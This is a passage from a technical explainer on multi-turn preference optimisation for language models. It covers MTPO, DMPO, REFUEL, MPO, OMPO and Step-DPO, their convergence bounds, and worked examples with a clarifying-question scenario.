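For single answers, Munos and colleagues had already found a way to avoid storing past policies. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, uses mirror descent, which multiplies the probability of each answer by an exponential function of its score and so changes the policy gradually. A KL penalty also pulls the policy towards the reference model, which lets the latest policy converge without averaging. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Lang and colleagues extended the approach to many turns with Multi-turn Preference Optimization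 (MTPO).

MTPO solves a regularised game, in which each player pays for departing from the reference model:

$$\mathcal{P}_\alpha(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi') - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \| \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The divergences are computed over whole trajectories, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, as $\beta$ did when there was a reward. A policy still scores exactly one half against a copy of itself, and the game has a unique Nash policy, $\pi^*_\alpha$.

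The penalty limits how far training can move the policy from the reference model. Against the reference model, the Nash policy's win probability minus the penalty must be at least one half. Since the win probability cannot exceed 1, the policy's divergence from the reference model is at most $1/(2\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit is 5 for a conversation of any length, so a longer conversation leaves less room for change per turn on average unless the developer lowers $\alpha$.

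To decide what to change at a given turn, MTPO needs a Q-function. Shani and colleagues define it as

$$Q_\alpha^{\pi,\pi'}(s_h,a_h) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\mathcal{P}(s_{H+1} \succ \pi') - \alpha\sum_{k=h}^{H}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})[s_k] \;\Big|\; s_h,a_h\Big].$$

The value of a reply is the probability that the conversation, continued from that reply, will beat one by $\pi'$, minus the expected penalties from this turn onwards. The policy $\pi$ continues from the current state, but the opponent $\pi'$ starts from the beginning of the episode. If the opponent also started from the current state, a policy playing against its own copy would win half the time from every state. A conversation the assistant had already ruined would then look as promising as one that was going well, and the assistant would have no reason to avoid ruining it.

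The earlier clarifying-question example shows how a first turn gets a score even though judges compare only final states. The judges preferred ASK to DIRECT with probability 0.65. Suppose the current policy asks half the time, and ignore the penalty. Against a copy of this policy, asking wins with probability $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.65 = 0.575$, and answering at once wins with probability 0.425. These probabilities are the scores for the two first-turn actions.

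The same calculation applies to a conversation of any length, starting from the final state and moving backwards. The value of a final state is its probability of beating the opponent, and the Bellman equation then gives the values of earlier states, less the penalty at each turn. This works because the KL divergence between two policies is the expected sum of their divergences at individual states. The user is the same under both policies, so the probabilities of the user's messages cancel in the ratio of the conversation's probabilities under the two policies. The logarithm turns the remaining product over turns into a sum.

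Scores at single turns are useful only if improving them improves the whole conversation. Shani and colleagues guarantee this with a value-difference lemma. Without the penalty terms, which also split by state, the lemma is

$$\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \bar\pi) - \mathcal{P}(\pi' \succ \bar\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_a \big(\pi(a|s_h) - \pi'(a|s_h)\big)\,Q^{\pi,\bar\pi}(s_h,a)\Big].$$

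The left side compares how often two policies beat the same opponent $\bar\pi$, and the right side adds up differences at individual states. If a new policy $\pi'$ moves probability towards replies with higher Q-values in every state, its win rate against that opponent cannot fall. The algorithm can therefore treat each state as a separate problem.

In each of these problems, MTPO uses the current policy $\pi_t$ as its own opponent and applies the update

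$$\pi_{t+1}(a|s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)^{\alpha\eta_t}\;\pi_t(a|s)^{1-\alpha\eta_t}\;e^{\eta_t Q_\alpha^{\pi_t,\pi_t}(s,a)},$$

where the learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the size of the step. The first two factors blend the reference model with the current policy, and the third favours replies that do well. In the clarifying-question example, a step with $\eta = 1$ and no penalty raises the probability of asking from 50% to 53.7%, and twenty such steps raise it to about 95%. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the reference model asks half the time, the process instead settles at about 82%. A policy that always asks would beat this one with probability 0.527, so the regularised Nash policy is not quite a Nash policy for the judge's own preferences.

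### What the convergence theorem guarantees

With the learning rate $\eta_t = 2/(\alpha(t+2))$, Shani and colleagues prove that at every iteration

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\alpha \| \pi_t) \le \frac{32\,H\,\mathbb{Q}^2}{\alpha^2(t+1)}.$$

The Q-function's values never exceed $\mathbb{Q}$ in size. The guarantee applies to the latest policy, so nothing has to be averaged or stored.

The proof begins by splitting the KL distance into its parts at single states. A standard inequality for mirror descent bounds the new distance in each state by a slightly smaller multiple of the old distance, plus an error from the size of the step and a term comparing the current policy's replies with the Nash policy's. The proof then averages over the states that the Nash policy visits. By the value-difference lemma, the comparison terms add up to $\mathcal{P}_\alpha(\pi_t \succ \pi_t) - \mathcal{P}_\alpha(\pi^*_\alpha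 \succ \pi_t)$. The first of these is one half and the second is at least one half, so the difference is never positive and the proof can drop it. Writing $D_t$ for the distance at iteration $t$, this leaves

$$D_{t+1} \le (1 - \alpha\eta_t)\,D_t + 8H\mathbb{Q}^2\eta_t^2.$$

Each iteration shrinks the previous distance and adds a small error. The chosen learning rate makes both effects fade at a pace that gives the $1/(t+1)$ bound.

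This rate bounds a KL distance, while the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate of Swamy and colleagues bounds a difference in win rates, so the two are not directly comparable. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL distance of $D$ between two policies changes the probability of a verdict by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, so MTPO's guarantee on win rates also shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$. The advantage of MTPO's guarantee is that it applies to the latest policy. Optimistic updates, which use a prediction of the next round's scores, can improve on such rates.

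The constants are large. With ten turns, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\mathbb{Q}$ as low as 1, bringing win rates within 0.1 of the Nash policy's takes up to 1.6 million iterations. Shani and colleagues guarantee only that $\mathbb{Q}$ is at most the larger of 1 and $4\alpha H \log(1/p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero probability that the reference model gives to any action. If that probability is one in a million, $\mathbb{Q}$ may be as high as 55, which multiplies the number of iterations by about 3,000. When an action is a whole reply, $p_{\min}$ is far smaller because it is a product of many token probabilities. These are worst-case limits, and actual training may need far fewer iterations.

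The single-turn bound for Nash-MD, $8/(\alpha^2(T+1))$, doesn't depend on $p_{\min}$. Nash-MD plays against a blend of the current policy and the reference model, and its scores are plain win probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. Shani and colleagues also analyse a multi-turn version with such a blend. Its bound has a constant of 9 instead of 32, but still depends on $\mathbb{Q}$ because the Q-function includes the penalties from later turns.

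The theorem also assumes a state space small enough to list, with exact Q-values and an update for every state at each iteration. A language model meets none of these conditions. Shani and colleagues trained a version that did better than single-turn methods in a simulated tutoring task, but it estimates values with a second network and omits the term that keeps each policy close to the previous one. The theorem is thus a reason to expect the method to work in principle, but it doesn't cover the neural version.

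### Fitting a reward model first

A developer can run almost the same algorithm with a fixed reward model. The developer fits Bradley–Terry scores to comparisons of finished conversations and replaces $\mathcal{P}(s_{H+1} \succ \pi_t)$ in the Q-function with the score $r(s_{H+1})$. Shani and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for this version, which converges to the policy with the best score after the KL penalty. The update and the treatment of credit across turns are the same as in MTPO. Only the target differs, because in MTPO each new policy is also a new opponent, so the target changes during training.

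The fixed target is simpler, but its scores may depend on the conversations used to fit it. Munos and colleagues explain that a reward model rates each answer relative to the others in its training data, whereas a preference model estimates how often people prefer one answer to another. This difference doesn't matter if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly and data are plentiful. But if Bradley–Terry doesn't hold, a reward model fitted to an early policy's conversations can give misleading scores to a later policy's conversations, and the developer has to refit it. The developer can keep using a preference model while adding new comparisons, although with limited data its quality also depends on its training data.

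Small changes in the group of raters can also greatly change a reward-maximising policy. Munos and colleagues imagine three types of rater whose combined preferences form a cycle. If the first type makes up 32.3% of raters and the other two 33.8% each, one answer scores slightly higher than the rest, and a policy that maximises the score always gives it. If the first type's share rises to 34.3%, a different answer scores highest and the policy always gives that one instead. The Nash policy gives each answer close to a third of the time in both cases. A KL penalty would soften the reward-maximising policy's switch.

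### Why direct preference optimisation needs changes

DPO avoids both the reward model and the reinforcement learning by means of some algebra. For a single answer $a$ to a prompt $s$, the policy with the highest reward after the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta},$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)} + \beta\log Z(s)$. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and two answers to the same prompt share the same $Z(s)$, so the normalising term cancels. The developer can then fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

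In a longer task, every state has its own normalising term, and two conversations pass through different states. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, point out that the terms then no longer cancel. How much this matters depends on who writes the next state. Suppose only the final state earns a score, and let $V(s)$ be $\beta$ times the logarithm of the normalising term at $s$, which is also the value of that state under the best policy. For the reply at turn $h$, divide the best policy's probability by the reference model's, and let $g_h$ be $\beta$ times the logarithm of that ratio. The single-turn algebra, applied at every turn and added up, gives

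$$r(s_{H+1}) = V(s_1) + \sum_{h=1}^{H} g_h + \sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(V(s_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{h+1})\,|\,s_h,a_h\big]\Big).$$

The two conversations share $V(s_1)$, so it cancels. The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better or worse each new state was than expected. When the model writes all the text, each action fully determines the next state, so the luck is zero and DPO also applies to tokens and reasoning steps. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) extends DPO to multi-step problems in this deterministic setting. In a conversation the luck remains, so if a user happens to volunteer a crucial detail, DPO on whole conversations credits the assistant's replies with the good ending.

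Shi and colleagues' remedy, Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization (DMPO), changes the penalty. Instead of comparing the two policies' actions in each state, it compares their occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits each state and action. A single normalising constant then covers all states. Trajectories of different lengths would contain this constant a different number of times, so DMPO also divides each trajectory's total by its (discounted) length, after which the constant cancels. The resulting loss resembles DPO's, except that the term for step $t$, counting from zero in a trajectory of $T$ steps, has the weight

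$$\phi(t,T) = \gamma^t\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^T},$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. For five steps and $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16. They depend only on a step's position. If an agent loses a comparison because of a mistake in its last step, that step gets the least blame and four sound steps get more.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that DMPO is an approximation, because there may be no policy that visits states as often as the formula requires. When only the last step earns a reward, the formula increases visits to good last steps without increasing visits to the steps that lead there. But in text, each state contains everything before it, so a policy that reaches an ending more often must also go through its beginning more often. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) still applies the method to agents that operate a computer through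 typed commands, pairing a higher-scoring trajectory with a lower-scoring one from the same automatically generated task.

### Comparing two continuations of the same conversation

Another way to make the normalising term cancel is to compare replies from the same state. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, do this with a method called REFUEL. The current policy holds a conversation up to a randomly chosen turn $h$ and then writes two different replies, $a$ and $a'$. It continues each version to the end, and a reward model scores the two finished conversations. The policy then learns by regression to satisfy

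$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(a|s_h)}{\pi_t(a|s_h)} - \log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(a'|s_h)}{\pi_t(a'|s_h)}\right) \approx r(s_{H+1}) - r(s'_{H+1}).$$

The difference between the final scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the two replies' Q-values. One pair of endings may reflect luck, but least-squares regression fits the average over many pairs, which cancels the luck out. REFUEL therefore gets a target for each turn from final scores alone, without the extra value network that MTPO uses.

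REFUEL also addresses a weakness in the common shortcut of training the model only on the last reply in recorded conversations. The earlier turns in those recordings come from another policy, but a deployed assistant has to continue from its own earlier turns, which may lead to situations it never saw in training. REFUEL therefore collects new conversations from the current policy in every round.

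Gao and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds at least one of the policies falls short of a chosen comparison policy by no more than a constant times

$$H\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}} + H\sqrt{C_s\,C_a\,\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the regression. The coverage number $C_s$ is the largest ratio of how often the comparison policy visits a state to how often the learner does, and $C_a$ is the same ratio for choosing a reply. If a good policy asks a clarifying question half the time in some state and the learner does so 1% of the time, $C_a$ is at least 50, which makes the second term about seven times larger than if the two policies agreed fully. Unlike MTPO's theorem, this one allows for imperfect regression, but its guarantee is weak for behaviour that the learner almost never tries.

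REFUEL requires two finished conversations from the same starting point for each training example. These are easy to produce with a simulated user, and Gao and colleagues used another language model for this. A real person, however, cannot answer two versions of the same turn without knowing about the first. REFUEL also relies on a reward model for whole conversations, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences.

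Self-play can be combined with a DPO-style loss if no other party acts during the episode. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai et al., 2026) applies this idea to diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise in many small steps. A judge compares only the finished images. The ideal update has the same form as MTPO's but treats the whole sequence of denoising steps as a single action, so two images made from the same prompt share one normalising term. Matching that update exactly would require each image's win rate against the current policy. Hu and colleagues instead use the observed winner and loser of each pair and train on one randomly chosen denoising step at a time. The randomness in those steps comes from the policy, so the problem of a lucky reply from a user doesn't arise.

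## How does a policy learn when every step is judged?

MTPO derives a score for every turn from one verdict at the end of the conversation. Wu and colleagues instead collect a verdict after every turn and train the policy to maximise the sum of its win probabilities across turns. The value of a reply therefore depends on how the conversation compares with a rival conversation at the current turn and at later ones.

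*Multi-Step Preference Optimization via Two-Player Markov Games*, by Wu, Viano and colleagues, presented two algorithms, Multi-step Preference Optimization (MPO) and an optimistic variant called OMPO. A 2025 preprint of the same work kept both. Wu and colleagues published the final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. Its abstract names only OMPO and describes the underlying method as mirror descent instead of gradient descent, but gives the same convergence rate in $\epsilon$. MPO is still worth understanding because it solves the same game without the optimistic step, so comparing the two isolates the effect of optimism. The constants below are from the 2025 preprint.

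### Two conversations that never meet

In this set-up, two copies of the model hold separate conversations from the same prompt, and only the judge's verdict connects them. Game theorists call a game with changing states a Markov game. In most Markov games, both players see and change the same state, as chess players do with the board. Here neither copy can see or affect the other's conversation, so Wu and colleagues call the game partially observable. The restriction makes sense because the trained model will have no rival conversation to consult when it talks to users.

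The Q-function now takes two conversations as input:

$$Q_h^{\pi,\pi'}(s,a,s',a') = \mathcal{P}\big((s,a) \succ (s',a')\big) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=h+1}^{H} \mathcal{P}(x_k \succ x'_k)\Big].$$

The first term is the verdict on the current turn, and the second adds up the expected verdicts on later turns. Since a player can't see $s'$ and $a'$, its policy has to rely on an average, $\bar Q_h^{\pi,\pi'}(s,a)$, over everything the opponent might have written by step $h$ from the same opening prompt.

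In the clarifying-question example, judges preferred ASK to DIRECT with probability 0.3 after turn one and 0.65 after turn two. Against a policy that asks half the time, ASK wins with probability 0.40 at turn one and 0.575 at turn two. These add up to 0.975, compared with 1.025 for DIRECT.

A policy playing against a copy of itself receives a total of $H/2$. Wu and colleagues call a policy an $\epsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium if no opponent can reduce its total below $H/2 - \epsilon$. Since $\epsilon$ applies to the total over $H$ steps, an $\epsilon$ of 0.5 in a ten-turn conversation allows an average shortfall of up to 0.05 per turn.

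### MPO: improving each state separately

As with MTPO, a value-difference lemma allows the algorithm to treat each state as a separate problem. For the summed objective $J$ and any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ facing the same opponent $\bar\pi$,

$$J(\pi,\bar\pi) - J(\pi',\bar\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_a \big(\pi(a|s_h) - \pi'(a|s_h)\big)\,\bar Q_h^{\pi',\bar\pi}(s_h,a)\Big].$$

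If both $\pi'$ and $\bar\pi$ are the current policy $\pi_t$, the left side is what some other policy $\pi$ would gain against it. The right side splits that gain into amounts at single states, and MPO tries to keep each of them small. Its update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a|s) \propto \pi_t(a|s)\,e^{\eta\,\bar Q_h^{\pi_t,\pi_t}(s,a)},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which Wu and colleagues write as $\beta$. MTPO's update has an extra factor that pulls the policy back towards the reference model at every iteration. MPO only starts from the reference model and can then move away from it without limit.

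With $\eta = 1$, one update lowers the probability of asking from 50% to 48.8%, whereas MTPO raised it to 53.7%. The two updates have the same form when MTPO's penalty is zero, so the gap comes entirely from the different verdicts.

The convergence proof adds up how much the policy loses in each state by not knowing the best reply in advance. Over $T$ rounds, a standard result for multiplicative updates bounds this loss by

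$$\frac{\log(1/p_{\min})}{\eta} + \eta\,T H^2,$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest probability that the reference model gives to any reply. The first term reflects a poor start, because a good reply that begins with a tiny probability takes many updates to become common. The second reflects the fact that each update responds to the last opponent and not the next one. It contains $H^2$ because a Q-value can be as large as $H$. The best learning rate balances the terms and brings the loss down to $2H\sqrt{T\log(1/p_{\min})}$.

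Adding up over $H$ steps multiplies this by $H$. The proof then doubles it to cover both sides of the game, and dividing by $T$ gives an average error of $4H^2\sqrt{\log(1/p_{\min})/T}$. MPO therefore reaches an $\epsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium after

$$T = \frac{16\,H^4\log(1/p_{\min})}{\epsilon^2}$$

updates. As in the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues, the guarantee covers an average of all the policies and not the latest one.

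This bound is $H^2$ times the bound of Swamy and colleagues for final-state feedback because the two measure error on different scales. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the rewards that arrive before the end. If $\delta$ is the average error in win probability per turn, then $\epsilon = H\delta$ and Wu and colleagues' bound becomes $16H^2\log(1/p_{\min})/\delta^2$. The bound of Swamy and colleagues, converted to win probabilities, is $16H^2\log A/\delta^2$. The two are identical if the reference model chooses among $A$ replies with equal probability.

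### OMPO: a game over occupancy measures

OMPO describes each player by its occupancy measure $d_h(s,a)$ instead of its policy. The two conversations develop independently once the prompt is fixed, so the probability of any pair of conversations is the product of their separate probabilities. For a given prompt, the total score is therefore

$$J = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\;\sum_{s,a,s',a'} d_h(s,a)\;\mathcal{P}\big((s,a)\succ(s',a')\big)\;d'_h(s',a').$$

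This score is linear in each player's occupancy measure. It isn't linear in the policy, because the probability of reaching a particular third turn is a product of reply probabilities at turns one, two and three. An occupancy measure must also be consistent from step to step:

$$\sum_a d_{h+1}(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} f(s\mid s',a')\,d_h(s',a').$$

The left side is how often the player is in state $s$ at the next step, and the right side is how often its earlier replies lead there. These constraints are linear too, so an average of two valid occupancy measures is also valid. The multi-turn game becomes one large game with linear payoffs, for which good algorithms exist. The player can recover its policy by dividing $d_h(s,a)$ by the total for that state.

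Earlier optimistic methods for Markov games assumed that both players observe a shared state. If applied here, they would produce a policy whose reply depended on the rival's conversation. Occupancy measures avoid this because each player's measure is defined only over that player's own states.

They also make the learning signal simpler. A Q-value changes whenever the opponent changes or the learner changes its own later replies. The payoff in the new game is the probability $r_h^t(s,a)$ that a conversation beats the current opponent's conversation at the same step, and it changes only when the opponent does. This matters for an algorithm that tries to predict the next payoff.

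### The optimistic step

At each round OMPO solves

$$d^{t+1} = \arg\max_{d}\;\; \eta\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big\langle d_h,\; 2r_h^t - r_h^{t-1}\big\rangle - \mathbb{D}(d, d^t),$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying entry by entry and adding up. The Bregman divergence $\mathbb{D}$ belongs to a family of distance-like measures that includes the KL divergence, and it keeps each new measure near the last one. Ordinary mirror descent would use $r^t$ alone. The optimistic version uses $r^t + (r^t - r^{t-1})$, which assumes that the payoffs will change next time by as much as they just did.

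In the three-answer cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Suppose the policy used to choose each answer a third of the time and now chooses A half the time and B and C a quarter each. C won 50% of its contests against the old policy and wins 54.2% against the new one. OMPO's optimistic score for C is $2 \times 0.542 - 0.5$, or about 0.583. Because payoffs are linear, this is exactly C's win rate against the policy that would result from repeating the same change, which chooses A two thirds of the time, so OMPO in effect scores C against a forecast of the opponent's next policy.

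In a cycle, ordinary updates respond to a policy that has already changed. With a small learning rate, each round moves the policy slightly further from the balanced mixture at the centre. The optimistic update turns a little earlier and moves the policy slightly closer to that mixture.

MPO's loss contains the term $\eta T H^2$, which grows with the number of rounds and forces the learning rate to shrink. In OMPO's proof, the corresponding term measures how much the payoffs changed between rounds. One player's payoffs change only as much as the other player's policy does, and the divergence contributes a negative term for every policy change. With a small enough fixed learning rate, these negative terms cancel the loss from prediction errors. The total loss then stays below a constant however long training lasts, so the average loss falls in proportion to $1/T$, which is faster than MPO's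 rate.

Let $d_{\min}$ be the smallest occupancy that the reference model gives to any state and reply. OMPO needs at most

$$T = \frac{10\,H\log(1/d_{\min})}{\eta\,\epsilon}$$

updates. Halving the error doubles this number, whereas it quadruples MPO's.

Wu and colleagues show that, with a suitable divergence, the algorithm can make the same update without listing occupancy measures. It computes a Q-function for the extrapolated reward $2r^t - r^{t-1}$ and then applies a multiplicative update to the policy. The learning rate at step $h$ is $\eta/(H-h+1)$, so the policy at the first turn of a ten-turn conversation changes a tenth as fast as at the last turn for the same difference in Q-values. The Q-function has to satisfy a "soft" Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is slightly above the average over replies, but the ordinary Bellman equation is a close approximation when $\eta$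 is small. As in SPO, the algorithm needs only one policy, which plays against itself.

Wu and colleagues compared the algorithms on ten random grid worlds, each with up to 100 states and between two and ten actions, which is small enough to calculate every Q-value exactly. They measured exploitability, the most that any opponent could gain against the policy, which is zero for a Nash policy. OMPO reached very low exploitability after about 100 updates, while MPO needed about 2,000. Their formula measures the current policy at each update, so the results also suggest that OMPO's latest policy can do well, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

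### Does step feedback produce the faster rate?

Wu and colleagues contrast the $1/\epsilon$ in OMPO's bound with the $1/\epsilon^2$ in the bounds of earlier methods for final-state feedback. This contrast doesn't show that feedback at every step makes learning faster, because MPO also receives feedback at every step and its bound still has $1/\epsilon^2$. Both algorithms in the grid-world test received step feedback, so the test measured the effect of optimism.

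Single-turn tasks provide another check. With $H = 1$, the only step is also the final one, and the two kinds of feedback are the same. Wu and colleagues show that OMPO's update then becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(a|s) \propto \pi_t(a|s)\,\exp\!\big[\eta\big(2\mathcal{P}(a \succ \pi_t) - \mathcal{P}(a \succ \pi_{t-1})\big)\big],$$

and that it keeps its advantage over the ordinary update, which uses only $\mathcal{P}(a \succ \pi_t)$.

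For longer tasks, final-state feedback is a special case of the per-step game. Suppose the judge declares a tie at every step before the last, giving each player one half per step. The total score is then $(H-1)/2$ plus the probability of winning at the end. The first term is the same for every policy, so the Nash policies are the same as those of the final-state game. In the clarifying-question example, ties at turn one change the totals to 1.075 for ASK and 0.925 for DIRECT. MPO's first update then raises the probability of asking to 53.7%, as MTPO's did.

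Ties satisfy all the conditions of OMPO's theorem, so the early comparisons don't have to carry information. The theorem requires preferences between 0 and 1 in which the two players' probabilities add up to 1, and a tie gives each player 1/2. Its conditions on the reference model, the divergence and the learning rate don't involve the judge. If a user's message or some other random event follows the model's last action, the last step's preference can be the average verdict over what might follow.

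The bound even improves when every earlier step is a tie, because only the last step's occupancy measure then affects the score, and the same proof applied to that measure alone doesn't need the factor $H$. The following table compares the bounds on one scale, where $\delta$ is the average error in win probability per judged step. The example has ten turns, 100 equally likely replies per turn under the reference model, a user whose messages are fully predictable, $\eta = 0.5$ for OMPO and $\delta = 0.1$.

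| Algorithm | What the judge compares | Maximum number of updates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO (Swamy and colleagues) | Final states | $16H^2\log A/\delta^2$ | 740,000 |
| MPO | Every step | $16H^2\log(1/p_{\min})/\delta^2$ | 740,000 |
| OMPO | Every step | $10\log(1/d_{\min})/(\eta\delta)$ | 9,200 |
| OMPO with ties before the end | Final states | $10\log(1/d_{\min})/(\eta\delta)$ | 9,200 |

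Switching from final-state to step feedback leaves both pairs of bounds unchanged, while adding optimism reduces the figure in the example by a factor of about 80. OMPO's bound still depends on the horizon $H$, because the occupancy of a complete conversation is a product over its turns, so $\log(1/d_{\min})$ grows roughly in proportion to $H$. The occupancy also accounts for the user's messages, so an unpredictable user makes $\log(1/d_{\min})$ larger.

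All these bounds count policy updates and assume exact win probabilities, which a developer has to estimate from verdicts. If each verdict is a yes or a no, measuring a win rate near one half with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 100 comparisons, and a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,500. Optimism doesn't remove the need for these comparisons. Because OMPO's bound leaves out this sampling, it isn't directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' bound, which counts the episodes an algorithm must play in an unfamiliar environment.

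### Comparing OMPO with MTPO

Measured in win rates, the bound that Lang and colleagues proved for MTPO shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ updates, so guaranteeing an error of at most $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ updates. The corresponding figure for OMPO is $1/\epsilon$, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the theorems concern different policies and different games.

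OMPO's guarantee covers the policy whose occupancy measure is the average over the policies produced during training. Suppose there were only two, one that asks a clarifying question 90% of the time and one that asks 10% of the time. The average policy asks half the time. After asking, it must give the first policy nine times the weight of the second when choosing its next reply, because the first was nine times as likely to have asked. To run the average policy, a developer would need to keep every past policy and work out how likely each was to have produced the conversation so far. MTPO's theorem applies to the model at the end of training.

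The targets differ as well. OMPO approaches a Nash policy for the judge's own preferences, while MTPO approaches that of the regularised game. A developer could use MTPO for the first goal by making the penalty weak. An opponent who ignores the penalty can beat MTPO's target by at most $\alpha H\log(1/p_{\min})$, as long as it uses only replies that the reference model could give. Allowing half of the error $\epsilon$ for this and half for incomplete training turns MTPO's theorem into a bound of about

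$$\frac{256\,H^3\log^2(1/p_{\min})}{\epsilon^4}$$

updates. The fourth power results from chaining worst-case inequalities, so MTPO may well be much faster. But a developer who wants to keep the penalty, as most do, gets no guarantee from OMPO's theorem, which covers only the game without it.

### From the theorem to a language model

The practical version of MPO uses approximations because no one can list every conversation or calculate its exact chance of winning. The current policy first generates a complete conversation. The algorithm then returns to each turn, samples further replies from the same state and continues each to the end. The judge is a small pre-trained model that takes two texts and outputs the probability that the first is better. The estimated Q-value of a reply is the sum of its win probabilities from that turn onwards, averaged over the samples. MPO therefore does not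 need the separate value network that MTPO trains.

The theory compares a reply with whatever the opponent might have written in a different conversation, while the practical version compares it with other replies to the same message. This can change the size of an update. Suppose a conversation has gone badly, and under the Bradley–Terry model two possible replies would bring its score to −4 or −5, while a typical rival conversation scores 0. Against the rival, the replies win 1.8% and 0.7% of the time, so choosing the better one barely changes the win rate. If the policy gives each reply half the time and each is compared with replies drawn from the policy, their average win rates are 62% and 38%. That gap is about twenty times as large, so the practical version makes a correspondingly larger update towards the better reply. Both comparisons favour the same reply under Bradley–Terry, but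 they can favour different replies when preferences are cyclic.

The multiplicative update also contains a normalising term, and calculating it would require a sum over every possible reply. In DPO and REFUEL this term cancels, but MPO has to guess it. Training minimises

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(a|s_h)}{\pi_t(a|s_h)} - \eta\Big(\hat Q_h(s_h,a) - \frac{H-h+1}{2}\Big)\right)^2,$$

where $\hat Q_h$ is the estimated Q-value. The fraction is the score that a reply would get by drawing every remaining comparison, so a reply that draws them all keeps its current probability. The guess suits comparisons between replies from the same state, because their average score is exactly one half per remaining turn. It would be wrong for the theoretical game. In the conversation that has gone badly, both replies would fall far short of one half, and the formula would try to lower the probability of each, although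 probabilities must add up to 1.

OMPO uses the same procedure with an extrapolated target. It doubles a reply's estimated score against the current policy and subtracts the reply's score against replies saved from the previous policy. A constant that the developer tunes replaces the guessed fraction. The first round has no previous policy, so OMPO's update in that round is the same as MPO's.

The most consequential approximation in the dialogue experiments was to ignore later turns when scoring replies. Wu and colleagues sampled five replies at each turn and scored them by that turn's preference alone. For a ten-turn conversation, this requires 50 generated replies and 100 pairwise comparisons, whereas continuing every sampled reply to the end would require 230 replies and 550 comparisons.

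It also makes the method short-sighted. ASK's score at turn one falls from 0.975 to 0.40 and DIRECT's from 1.025 to 0.60, so the first update with $\eta = 1$ lowers the probability of asking to 45.0% instead of 48.8%. Later success can no longer compensate for a poor first verdict, and the value-difference lemma no longer connects the update to the game's total score. The developer is then applying a single-turn method at every turn. Wu and colleagues report that including the later turns helped slightly in the first two training rounds and made little difference by the third. Their benchmark includes conversations with largely unrelated questions, where looking ahead should matter least.

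The mathematics experiments instead used only the comparison of finished solutions, so OMPO was a final-state method there, much like the special case with ties. The runs were also short, with three rounds for dialogue and two for mathematics. The convergence theorems describe what happens over hundreds or thousands of exact updates, so results after two or three approximate ones can't confirm them.

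### Step-DPO: two next steps from one correct beginning

Step-DPO, which Lai and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a language model on individual steps of mathematical reasoning. As Wu and colleagues describe it, GPT-4 finds the first incorrect step in a faulty solution. The language model then continues from just before that step to obtain a correct solution. Each training example consists of the problem, the correct steps before the error, the faulty step and a correct replacement.

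Let $s$ be the problem with its correct steps, $a^+$ the replacement and $a^-$ the faulty step. Training uses the DPO loss with $s$ in place of the prompt:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^+|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+|s)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a^-|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-|s)}\right).$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability, and $\beta$ is again the strength of the KL penalty. Both steps follow the same text, so the normalising term that obstructs DPO on whole conversations cancels. Step-DPO also assigns credit precisely, because its loss leaves out the sound steps before a mistake. If a solution goes wrong at its eighth step, DPO on whole solutions lowers the probability of the first seven steps along with the mistake, unless the preferred solution shares them.

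But someone has to find the mistake. Wu and colleagues point out that locating an incorrect step is considerably harder than saying which of two answers is better, and that Lai and colleagues also needed the correct answers to the problems. Another 2024 method, by Lu and colleagues, avoids the search by generating a mistake. It starts partway through a correct solution and samples at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, until the model reaches a wrong answer. The developer then knows where the two solutions diverge, though the error may come some steps later.

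Correctness is also an incomplete guide to a step's value. An algebraic manipulation can be valid without helping to solve the problem. A search for the first incorrect step would not flag it, but the Q-function would give it a low score because the policy rarely reaches the answer from there. A policy can also sometimes recover from a small error, so an incorrect step does not always have a low Q-value. Step-DPO's labels match the Q-function best where an error usually makes the rest of the solution wrong.

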